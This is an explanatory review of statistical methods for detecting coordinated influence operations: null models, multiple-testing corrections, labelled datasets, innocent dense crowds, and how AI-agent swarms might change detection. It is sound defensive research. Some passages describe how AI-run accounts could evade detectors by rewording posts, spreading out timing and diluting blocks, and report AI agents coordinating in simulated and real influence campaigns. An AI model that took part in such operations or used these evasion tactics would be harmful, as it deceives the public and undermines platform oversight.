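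In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. The probability of a similarity that high arising by chance was below 1% for the less active pair but over 90% for the more active pair, whose accounts were less alike than chance would predict. Any fixed similarity threshold would treat both pairs the same.

This correction doesn't make the detector reliable on every operation. Silva and colleagues measured how often it ranked a random coordinated account as more suspicious than a random control account. The version that performed best on average did so 97% of the time for the Cuban operation and almost always for one from Venezuela, but only 34% of the time for one from Iran, which is worse than guessing. They also kept only accounts with enough activity to compare. For an operation from the United Arab Emirates, this left 2,822 coordinated accounts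 and 450 controls, so even flagging accounts at random would have a precision of 86%.

A configuration model estimates popularity from data that include the operator's own actions, so a large operation makes its targets look more popular and its accounts less suspicious. The model also doesn't account for shared interests, and Silva and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overlap they find may reflect these rather than coordination.

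### Correcting for millions of comparisons

Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs. If every account acted independently and the null model were perfect, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still produce 2.5 million false links.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a pair would need a p-value below $0.05/50{,}000{,}000$, or $10^{-9}$. This keeps the chance of any false link below 5%, but it can miss many real ones. It also requires very precise p-values. Silva and colleagues used 100,000 random draws for each comparison, so their smallest possible p-value was about $10^{-5}$, and no pair could have passed a correction for 50 million tests. They didn't correct for multiple tests, and they say their final scores should not be read as calibrated p-values.

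A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted links that are false. *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers* (2023) does this after applying the bipartite configuration model. The usual procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $r$ where the p-value is at most $0.05\,r/m$, and accepts every link up to that point. If 1,000 of the 50 million pairs pass, the cut-off is $10^{-6}$, a thousand times looser than Bonferroni's.

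Neither correction limits the share of flagged *accounts* that are false positives. Suppose a detector finds all 1,225 links among an operator's 50 accounts, and 5% of the links it accepts are false. That leaves about 64 false links, which could connect 128 different ordinary accounts. If the analyst flagged every account with a link, only 50 of 178 would be coordinated, a precision of 28%. Requiring each account to have several links to the same group would remove most of these errors if the false links were scattered, but not if they were concentrated within a group such as a fan club.

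### Twenty-six operations and four null models

The largest test of how the choice of null model affects detection is in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, where Iannucci and colleagues examined 26 labelled operations. They looked at seven kinds of action: hashtags, links, mentions, replies to the same post, replies to the same account, reposts of the same post, and reposts of the same account. For each operation, each kind of action produced a layer linking accounts that acted on the same item. There were 199 layers, including those that pooled all seven kinds.

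For each item that two accounts had both acted on, the researchers measured the average gap between one account's action and the other's next action. They then randomised the timestamps 100 times to see how often chance produced a gap at least as short, and combined the results across items into one p-value for each pair. Unlike a configuration model, this procedure doesn't change which accounts acted on which items, so it tests only whether the timing is suspicious. It would miss accounts that promoted the same obscure posts at unrelated times.

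The four null models differ in how they randomise the times:

- **Uniform-modality** spreads actions evenly over the whole period in which anyone in the data performed that kind of action.
- **Uniform-account** spreads each account's actions evenly between its own first and last action.
- **Account-activity** keeps the date of each action and redraws the hour from the account's usual hours on that day of the week.
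- **Item-virality** redraws the times from those at which all accounts acted on the item, so a rush to a viral post isn't suspicious.

Iannucci and colleagues converted the p-values to scores that should average 0 for independent accounts. They then used the detection boundaries to predict whether detection in each layer would be easy, hard or impossible. The F1 scores below compare a spectral method's results with the labelled accounts present in each layer.

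| Null model | Easy layers | Typical control score | Average labelled score | Median F1 in easy layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 84% | 0.055 | 3.43 | 0.62 |
| Uniform-account | 81% | 0.021 | 2.57 | 0.66 |
| Account-activity | 54% | 0.005 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Item-virality | 36% | −0.002 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The boundaries predicted failure well but success less reliably. In hard and impossible layers, the median F1 was at most 0.04 under every null model. In easy layers, the median was 0.66, so half of them scored lower than that.

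The spectral method's best median F1 against all the labelled accounts in an operation was 0.62, for reposts of the same post under the uniform-account model. The best of the 20 methods in the team's earlier comparison reached 0.39. Both figures are optimistic, because the researchers gave the spectral method the number of labelled accounts to look for and scored each earlier method on whichever cluster best matched the labels. An analyst investigating an unknown operation would know neither the number of accounts nor which cluster was the best match.

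Pooling the seven kinds of action made detection easier in theory but produced worse groups. The pooled layer was in the easy regime for between 18 and 23 of the 26 operations, depending on the null model. Every operation that was easy in the pooled layer was also easy for at least one single kind of action, and recovery was lower than in the easy single-action layers. One reason is that a typical pair had acted together in only 1.34 of the seven ways, so most of the scores that pooling was meant to combine didn't exist.

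### Dense groups that weren't the operation

The researchers also ran a peeling search that didn't know the size of the group, and compared the density of its result with what it found after they had shuffled the scores. These are the results under the account-activity model:

| Predicted regime | Layers | Significantly dense set found | Set matched the operation better than chance | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
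| Impossible | 51 | 47 | 15 | 0.00 |
| Hard | 24 | 21 | 8 | 0.01 |
| Easy | 107 | 105 | 82 | 0.26 |
| No measurable signal | 17 | 17 | 7 | 0.08 |

The search found a significantly dense set in 190 of the 199 layers, including nearly all the layers where the operation should have been impossible to detect. Under the other null models, the count ranged from 181 to 192. A significant result therefore gave almost no information about whether the search had found the operation.

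In the pooled layers, the spectral method's groups had a median precision of 4% to 22%, depending on the null model. The groups consisted mostly of control accounts, and their scores were typically 1.5 to 3.8 times as high as those of the labelled accounts. So some groups of supposedly ordinary users had more synchronised timing than the state operations. Some of these users may be unlabelled spammers, and others people reacting to the same news.

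Shuffling the scores is the wrong test because it only checks whether the high scores are clustered or scattered at random, and ordinary people with common interests also produce clusters. A smaller p-value from the same test wouldn't help distinguish these people from coordinated accounts.

### Calibration, separation and a possible artefact

A calibrated null model gives control accounts an average score of 0. The account-activity and item-virality models come closest to this, but they also treat some of the operation's own timing as ordinary, so its accounts stand out less. The uniform models separate labelled accounts from controls much better, partly because they treat daily routines and reactions to breaking news as suspicious. A platform that chose its null model by F1 alone would therefore choose a uniform model, even though these models are known to misrepresent ordinary users' behaviour.

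The item-virality model fails in a different way. Many items in the data have only two accounts. If each acted once, redrawing the times from those two actions can never produce a longer gap than the real one, so the p-value is always 1 even if the accounts acted seconds apart. Iannucci and colleagues found no measurable signal in half of the layers under this model. On the full platform, many of these items would have had more accounts, so the model might have worked better.

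They also suspect that the uniform models owe some of their success to how the data were collected. The data include every post from an operation's accounts, often over several years, but for a control account they include at most 100 posts from each day on which it used one of the operation's hashtags. Suppose two accounts repost something an hour apart. The chance of two random times being that close is about 8% if the data cover one day for each account, and about 0.005% if they cover five years. Under the uniform-account model, the same behaviour would look far more suspicious in the operation's accounts simply because their records are longer.

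Another explanation is that Twitter mostly caught careless operations. Accounts that imitated the timing of ordinary users may have escaped detection and never entered the data. In either case, F1 scores would be lower for a more careful operation, and the false-positive rate would be higher for users whose full history is available than for the briefly observed controls.

### Ways to estimate the error

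Researchers have used four main kinds of test data, and each leaves out a different type of mistake.

| Test data | What they measure well | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks injected into a real or synthetic graph | Recall at a known size and density | Operators who behave differently from the injected block, and genuine crowds if the background is synthetic |
| Accounts that a platform has taken down | Recall on real operations | Operations that the platform didn't catch |
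| Matched control accounts | False positives among people discussing the same topic | Unlabelled spammers among the controls, and people who discuss other topics |
| Hand-labelled random samples | Precision on the accounts actually flagged | Coordinated accounts that look ordinary one at a time |

Simulated campaigns run by AI agents also come with perfect labels, but they have the same weakness as injected blocks.

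*Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) combines takedown labels with matched control accounts. Iannucci and colleagues used this collection, and Silva and colleagues took their nine operations from it. Seckin, Pote and colleagues started with 26 campaigns that a platform had attributed to 16 state actors. For each campaign, they listed the hashtags its accounts had used and found other accounts that used the same hashtags on the same dates. This gave them over 13 million posts by 303,000 control accounts.

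Matching by hashtag makes the test harder and more realistic than choosing random users, who might never have discussed the topic. But the match is incomplete. In the median campaign, control accounts used only 31% of the operation's hashtags and posted on 44% of the days the operation was active. Matching on popular hashtags also tends to select very active users.

Seckin and colleagues point out that a search for a hashtag such as #crypto may pick up accounts run by a cryptocurrency spammer. A detector would be right to flag these accounts as coordinated, but the test would count them as false positives. This makes measured precision too low, while the short control histories can make it too high. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

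Labelling flagged accounts by hand can reveal low precision quickly. In the million-account example, a reviewer who checked 100 random flagged accounts would find only about seven that were coordinated. Confirming a false-positive rate of 0.009% by checking ordinary accounts would instead take a sample of over 33,000 with no false positives. Sampling flagged accounts also avoids having to guess the base rate.

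Reviewers shouldn't know which accounts the detector flagged, so the sample has to include unflagged accounts too, as it did when Hooi and colleagues checked the block FRAUDAR found on Twitter. Reviewers also need evidence about the group as well as each account, because a well-made fake persona may look ordinary on its own.

### Thirteen states that seemed to cooperate

Control accounts can overturn a finding. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, examined the accounts that Twitter had attributed to states and reported "intentional, strategic interaction amongst thirteen different states". Their case studies included Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran.

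Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, using the 26 campaigns and their matched controls. When they combined all the accounts for each state, some pairs of states seemed connected. For instance, accounts from the operations of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates interacted with those from Qatar's. But people in neighbouring countries who discuss the same events also reply to one another, so they checked whether the operations' accounts did so more than ordinary users did.

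For retweets and replies, they gave each account a score for its interest in another state's operation:

$$\text{score}=\frac{x}{a}\times\frac{x}{n}.$$

Here $x$ is how often the account retweeted or replied to accounts in that operation, $a$ is its total number of retweets or replies, and $n$ is the number of original posts the operation produced. If 10 of an account's 100 retweets were of accounts in an operation with 50 original posts, it would score $0.1\times0.2=0.02$. Dividing by both totals keeps an account from scoring high just because it is very active or the operation is very large.

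They also compared accounts from different states by five kinds of similarity: retweeting the same posts, retweeting within 10 seconds, and using the same links, hashtags or wording. For each, they ranked the operations' and controls' scores together and used a Mann–Whitney test to check whether the operations' scores tended to rank higher.

None of the 197 tests was significant. Pantè and colleagues list nine comparisons in which the operations scored higher than the controls, with p-values between 0.39 and 0.61. For Egypt and the United Arab Emirates with Qatar, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. Pantè and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, but it made no difference with p-values this high.

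This removes the evidence for cooperation between states, but doesn't prove that none took place. The test checks for a shift across all the accounts or links compared, so it could miss a handful of operators who worked with a foreign counterpart among hundreds who didn't. The controls also have the weaknesses that Seckin and colleagues describe. But the burden of proof was on those who originally claimed cooperation, and they made no comparison with ordinary users.

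### Fake and authentic trends

Turkish Twitter is an unusual source of labels that don't depend on the graph. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019) describes services that pushed slogans onto the list of trending topics by having many accounts post them at once and then delete the posts. The text of these posts appeared to come from a list of Turkish words and phrases. The deletions and the odd wording identify an attack.

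In *Large Engagement Networks for Classifying Coordinated Campaigns and Organic Twitter Trends* (2025), Gopalakrishnan, Hossain and colleagues used such attacks to build a test. They collected over 300 networks of users who reposted, replied to or quoted posts in fake and authentic trends, averaging about 11,000 users each. Leading graph neural networks, which learn to classify graphs from examples, gave only mediocre results. In *Density-Aware Walks for Coordinated Campaign Detection* (2025), the same team added information about how dense the network was around each user, which improved accuracy in telling fake trends from authentic ones by nearly 12%.

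Density is therefore some evidence of whether a trend is fake, but the labels apply to trends, not accounts. Once a slogan is trending, real people see it and join in, so a platform that penalised everyone in the network would penalise them along with the operator. The data also cover only one tactic in one country, so a classifier may have learned features of Turkish trends rather than general signs of coordination.

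### Crowds that form blocks on their own

Smith and colleagues note that people with similar interests and opinions can easily promote the same narratives, and that in a large enough population, some of them will also share whatever traits an operator's accounts have in common. Di Marco and colleagues give viral trends, memes and hashtag cascades as examples of unplanned synchronisation.

Other crowds do plan their actions, and they do so openly. Gun-control supporters let the Backfire Trump app post for them, and some accounts copied a Quaker group's call for a ceasefire in Gaza. Fan clubs ask members to like every new post, and members with notifications switched on will do so within minutes. Their likes fit CopyCatch's definition of lockstep as well as a like farm's do.

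Accounts run by local papers with the same owner can also form dense blocks, because the papers often publish the same agency stories and the accounts may post the links at the same scheduled times. In a resource graph, the accounts may also share an office network and a publishing tool, since they are under common control that nobody is hiding.

Politicians are another source of repeated overlap, since members of a party tend to promote the same announcements. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) used members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament as one of four comparison groups for state operations. The others were academics and security researchers, users of a trending hashtag, and popular accounts. The comparison was meant to test whether coordination patterns are unique to state operations, which is a much better way to evaluate a detector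 than checking whether it can separate an operation from random users.

*Followback Clusters, Satellite Audiences, and Bridge Nodes* (Beers, Schafer and colleagues, 2023) identified "followback communities" in Twitter discussions of the 2020 US election. Members of these communities build an audience by following those who follow them, so a follower graph may show a nearly complete block of real people. A seller of fake followers could produce much the same block, and FRAUDAR cannot distinguish the two using only the follows.

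A dense block can also contain both genuine users and accounts run by an operation. Smith and colleagues mention that in 2017 both Russia and Iran ran accounts that posed as supporters of Black Lives Matter. These accounts shared hashtags and targets with real activists, so a block drawn around them could easily include the activists too. Reviewers can look for a public call to action, a declared organisation or years of unrelated personal activity, all of which support an innocent explanation. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence of an operation, because many genuine users organise in private chats and some have new accounts.

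### What to report before penalising accounts

A flagged group is a reason to investigate. Before a platform acts on it, the people responsible for the decision need a report that covers at least the following:

1. **The population.** How many accounts did the detector examine, how did the analyst select them, and how many did it flag? Accounts that the filters discarded can't count as correctly cleared.
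2. **The null model.** Which patterns does it treat as ordinary, such as activity, popularity, daily routines or reactions to news? How often did the detector flag control accounts from the same discussion and with histories of similar length?
3. **The search.** How many pairs, groups, time windows and thresholds did the analyst try, and how does the result allow for that?
4. **Precision at the cut-off in use.** This should come from a blind review of randomly chosen flagged accounts, with the sample size, the margin of error and the expected number of innocent people affected.
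5. **The innocent explanations.** Did reviewers check for a fan club, a campaign, a shared employer or a popular event, and what did they find?
6. **The evidence for each account.** A person who liked three of a group's 20 posts has a much weaker connection to it than one who liked 19.
7. **Deception, control and AI operation.** Each needs its own evidence, because the block supports only the claim that the accounts behaved alike.

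Errors in this field tend to come in groups. If a detector flags ten clusters of 100 accounts and one is a fan club, its precision is 90%, but all 100 mistakes affect the same community. The next run might flag three fan clubs or none, so a sample of several hundred accounts from one run is less useful for predicting future runs than a sample that large would normally be. Results from many separate clusters are more informative.

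The precision required also depends on the penalty. Facebook's month-long block on new Likes from accounts caught by CopyCatch was a temporary nuisance for innocent users. A permanent ban, or a public accusation of working for a foreign government, requires much higher precision and a way to appeal to someone who can see the evidence.

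## What changes when AI agents run the accounts

Searching for dense blocks works because operators have a limited number of accounts, use each one many times, finish jobs quickly and send their accounts to the same targets. AI agents make some of these habits much easier to give up than others.

### The case that swarms will go undetected

Schroeder and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

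Detectors flag accounts that are too similar to be independent. Agents with realistic profile pictures, local slang and uneven posting rhythms would look less alike, so detectors built to catch copied text and synchronised posting could miss them. Operators might also train agents to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements.

This is a forecast, and there are no measurements in the article to support it. The article still recommends that platforms continuously scan live traffic for unusual coordination, to make manipulation harder and more expensive rather than to stop all of it.

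The forecast is most convincing about wording, but the account–target graph doesn't record wording. If 50 agents each write a different comment under the same post, the graph has the same 50 edges as if they had all pasted one comment. To make the block less dense, an operator has to vary the targets, or the timing if the detector uses it.

### Which assumptions still hold

AI mainly saves the labour of running accounts, which remain about as scarce as before. A language model can invent a persona, but it can't supply a working phone number or an account with years of history. IntelEye used AI to run its accounts and still had to buy 10,000 to get about 1,000 that worked. Accounts were never very scarce for a well-funded operator, though. X announced in August 2026 that it had found a farm of about 200,000, and verifying that many by text message would cost about \$52,000 at the average American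 price the Cambridge researchers found.

Cheaper labour could reduce reuse, because an operator who can manage thousands of personas doesn't need to use each one as heavily. But operators still have good reason to reuse an established persona, and persistent identities are part of what defines a swarm. Spreading the work over more accounts weakens the block slowly, since halving the strength of its spectral pattern takes four times as many accounts. If the block becomes thin enough, though, fast tests no longer work.

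Acting at nearly the same time was already the easiest habit for coordinated accounts to drop. BoostLikes delivered its Likes over two weeks in 2014, long before AI agents could run accounts. Agents can make slow activity look more natural, for instance by joining a conversation when it reaches them. They still have to meet the customer's deadline, and they can't spread their activity over weeks if people forget the post within a day.

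Overlapping targets are the hardest to avoid, because the operator's goal is often to make particular things look popular. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to like posts so that a narrative seems widely supported. In the denser version of the larger example, the operator wants 40 extra accounts on each of 20 posts. Even if 800 accounts acted once each and left no block, each post would have about 140 accounts instead of 100, which is four standard deviations above average. Popularity varies far more on a real platform, so the same excess there would be weak evidence of coordination. Camouflage doesn't lower the score of any block that remains, and the Zarankiewicz bounds still limit how many actions AI-run accounts can take without forming a complete block.

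Some operations promote an idea rather than a particular post. If every agent writes its own posts, with no shared link, hashtag or recipient, the accounts have no target in common in the graph. An analyst can create one by treating all posts that make the same claim as a single target. The edges then depend on a judgement about what each post means, so agents can still hide the connection by rewording their posts.

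### Agents that coordinated in a simulation

Orlando and colleagues tested what AI agents do when they share a goal but nobody directs their individual actions. They simulated a social network with 50 agents, all using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Ten belonged to an influence operation that promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts. Half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed.

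The researchers compared three conditions, with three runs of 50 steps for each:

1. **Goal only:** The operation's agents knew the goal but not who their teammates were.
2. **Known teammates:** They also had a list of their teammates' names.
3. **Joint planning:** Every five steps, they also reviewed their results and each proposed three recommendations. A separate agent combined these into five strategies for the whole group.

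| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the operation's re-shares that went to its own members | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Share of possible ties within the operation that were present | 74% | 89% | 89% | – |
| Similarity of re-shared posts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of the agents' own posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |

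If the operation's agents had picked accounts to re-share at random, only about 18% of their re-shares would have gone to teammates (9 of the 49 other agents). The third row shows the cosine similarity used in projection, which gives rarer posts more weight. By this measure, the operation's agents were about three times as similar to each other as ordinary agents were.

The strategies from joint planning also resembled those of real operations. The agents recommended promoting one another, using the same key phrases and boosting posts that were already doing well. Even without joint planning, one agent's stated reason for re-sharing a post was that several teammates had already engaged with it. Agents that adapt to feedback may therefore converge on the same targets, which makes a block denser.

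It is less clear how much of this was spontaneous. The main text says that the agents had no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but the appendix says that the prompt for the second condition added "explicit instructions for coordination". The goal-only condition is better evidence of spontaneous coordination, though even there the agents may have recognised one another by the hashtag, which only they knew at the start. Their similar instructions could also partly explain why they wrote and shared similar things.

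The agents weren't asked to avoid detection either, so the experiment shows their default behaviour rather than what a careful operator could achieve. One account in five in the experiment belonged to the operation, compared with about one in a thousand in the Twitter discussions that Smith and colleagues studied. Orlando and colleagues measured similarity but didn't test a detector. Their significance tests for re-sharing treat pairs of agents as independent, although each agent belongs to nine pairs within the operation, so the small differences between conditions are less certain than the p-values indicate.

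### How detectors did on test beds

*TeleTwin* does test detectors, but they compare pairs of Telegram channels, which broadcast messages to subscribers, and none searches for dense blocks. The researchers used a language model to write fictional campaigns and inserted them into real messages from up to 195 channels. Each campaign had 5 to 20 channels, which also published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. Nobody posted the campaigns on Telegram itself.

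The table shows how often each detector ranked a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| What channels had in common | Easier campaigns | Harder campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copied posts | 0.36–0.53 when each channel reworded them |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 when all posted within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when posts were spread over six hours |
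| Links | Perfect when posts shared a link | Uninformative without one |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 for reworded claims with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague claims |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one vague post a day |

The link detector is closest to an account–target graph, because links are a kind of target. Rewording didn't affect it as long as the link stayed. Comparing meanings worked even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and the other half in English.

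The last figure in the table overstates how well the detector works. With one vague post a day, at most about one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, a threshold that caught 80% of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6% of ordinary ones. With ten campaign channels, that means about 8 correct flags and 32 false ones, a precision of around 20%. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of the alternative-geopolitics channels and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups had only a few channels, so these rates are uncertain.

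The researchers then ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram where AI agents also operated the ordinary channels, and every detector failed. The detector based on meaning scored only 0.57 to 0.61, and catching 80% of the campaign's channels required flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary ones. The campaign channels published more cover posts in this test, but the main problem was that the ordinary channels were already so similar to each other. In some runs, ordinary agents could also see the campaign's posts, and 10 to 15 channels began repeating its claims. Several of these channels were among the false positives.

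The second test bed is larger but has no detection results. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated influence campaigns, including the audience's reactions, in ten phases from reconnaissance to evaluation. The main runs had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 accounts working for the operation, and the largest had ten times as many of each. The operation scored a perfect 1.000 for coordinated posting, but the paper reports this score only for runs with an operation, so there is no comparison with ordinary users. Because the system records which accounts belong to the operation and what they do, other researchers could use it to produce labelled account–target graphs.

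### Evidence from real platforms

*TeleTwin* cites earlier research that found networks of automated accounts posting model-written text on real platforms. That research shows that AI wrote the posts, but not that it chose what the accounts did. Anthropic described a clearer case in 2025, in which its model Claude chose how the accounts reacted to posts. The evidence on IntelEye comes from a New York Times investigation and the company's own description.

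The much larger network on X is weaker evidence of AI operation. Crowdfund Insider's *China Bots Identified as Fomenting Dissent in the US on X* quotes X as saying that its Safety team found the 200,000 accounts while investigating suspected Chinese influence operations. Just 200 of them were posting about AI and energy policy, saying, for example, that data centres raise household electricity bills. X said some of the posts contained AI-generated cartoons, and Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* says the images were likely made with ChatGPT. A person or a simple script could have posted the images, so AI operation is at most a suspicion.

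Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported on a similar campaign in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which described two banned clusters of ChatGPT accounts, likely from China. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), users had asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. So AI helped build automation that could then run without using a model to make decisions.

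In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI identified both through ChatGPT accounts, which it banned. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating campaign content with it (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). They also ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of the material it published seemed to be original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Iranian operation used seven fake journalists and placed nearly 100 articles (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026).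 OpenAI showed that people had used AI in both operations, but not that AI agents ran their social-media accounts.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, put such operations on a four-level scale:

1. People use AI to produce content.
2. People direct a network of synthetic personas.
3. Agents adapt their messages and targets with less supervision.
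4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

They found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. OpenAI's October cases mostly belong at the first level. The accounts that Claude helped run are closer to the second or third, depending on how much the operator decided in advance.

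There may also be undetected swarms. Most of the labelled operations researchers use to test detectors came from Twitter's takedowns, before AI agents could run accounts like these. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, notes that X's announcement in August was the kind of exposure Twitter used to do regularly. Unless platforms disclose more operations, including what the accounts did, researchers can't measure how well block detectors work on AI-run operations.

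### Telling AI from people by their timing

A block can't show whether AI ran its accounts. An edge records only that an account acted on a target, so a person, a script and an AI agent that liked the same posts have identical rows in the matrix. Exact timestamps add some information, but an account that posts every four hours may be run by a simple script rather than an AI agent.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use timing to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its agents typically wake at intervals of four hours or more, look at the site and decide whether to post. A person can also tell an agent to post at any time, which makes its schedule less regular.

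Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between.

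These percentages depend on how well regular timing indicates autonomy. An autonomous agent could post irregularly because it found little worth answering on some visits. Neither post content nor owner characteristics had a significant association with timing, so the main evidence for the timing measure comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which all agents had to log in again. Among agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li attributes this to autonomous agents having to wait for their owners to notice the outage. However, the share of agents that looked autonomous rose to 47.9% over the next few days, which Li attributes to scheduled agents returning without manual help. These explanations contradict each other, which weakens the validation of the timing measure.

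The method also relies on the schedule Moltbook's agents follow. On X or Facebook, where people, scripts and agents all post, regular timing would be weaker evidence that an AI runs the account.

Moltbook also provides a real example of varied text failing to hide coordination. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the data Li used for this analysis. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Very active accounts will comment on many of the same posts by chance, but rarely within seconds of each other. The four accounts' comments had an average similarity of 0.16, compared with 0.26 for other accounts, so a detector based on repeated text would have rated them less suspicious than average. Li concludes from the timing that one person controlled all four, although the varied text could also mean that there were several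 operators.

### Could independent agents form innocent blocks?

Many people may soon use AI agents to read and react to posts for them. Schroeder and colleagues note that such tools could help people take part in public life if those people are open about using them. If thousands of these agents use the same model, they may choose the same posts even if their owners don't coordinate.

The best evidence for this comes from *TeleTwin*. Its 100 simulated channels all used one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, but had different descriptions, histories and example posts, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still chose the same items more often than the real channels did. Four or more channels forwarded the same message in 3.2% of the simulated cascades, compared with 1.1% of the real ones. The largest cascade reached 12 channels in the simulation and 6 in the real data. In a separate week of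 the simulation, a typical ordinary channel's score for similarity of meaning was about 40 times higher than in the real data.

This evidence comes from only one model in one simulation, and its agents focused too much on the war in Gaza and the conflict with Iran. In Orlando and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary agents also shared a model, and their re-shares were much less alike than those of the operation's agents. That suggests a shared model doesn't make independent agents look as coordinated as agents that work as a team. But the experiment had no human users, so we can't tell whether the ordinary agents were more alike than people would have been.

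Moltbook shows that shared instructions can have a similar effect. The platform gave agents a file that suggested, for example, sharing something they had helped "your human" with. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of posts used the phrase "my human" or something similar. An analyst who made a column for that phrase would have found a large group of accounts that used it, many of which were probably just following the file. Feeds may also push agents towards the same targets. In Li's data, 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts rather than mentions or trending posts.

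Nobody seems to have measured how dense the resulting blocks would be in an account–target graph, but their density could determine whether a detector ranks them above an operator's block. Suppose 500 people use the same AI assistant, and each person's assistant independently likes each of 20 prominent posts with probability 0.3. Their likes would form a block with about 3,000 edges and a singular value of about $0.3\times\sqrt{500\times20}=30$. The operator's block in the larger example has a singular value of 25, so a spectral method would rank the assistants' block higher. Peeling would rank it lower, because its average-degree density is $3{,}000/520$, or 5.8, compared with 11.4 for the operator's block.

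Timing could make the confusion worse. If many assistants run at the same default times, they may like the same post within minutes of each other, which would look suspicious under a null model based on human routines. A better control group would be other independent accounts that use the same model and similar default settings, but platforms would need information from outside the graph to identify them.
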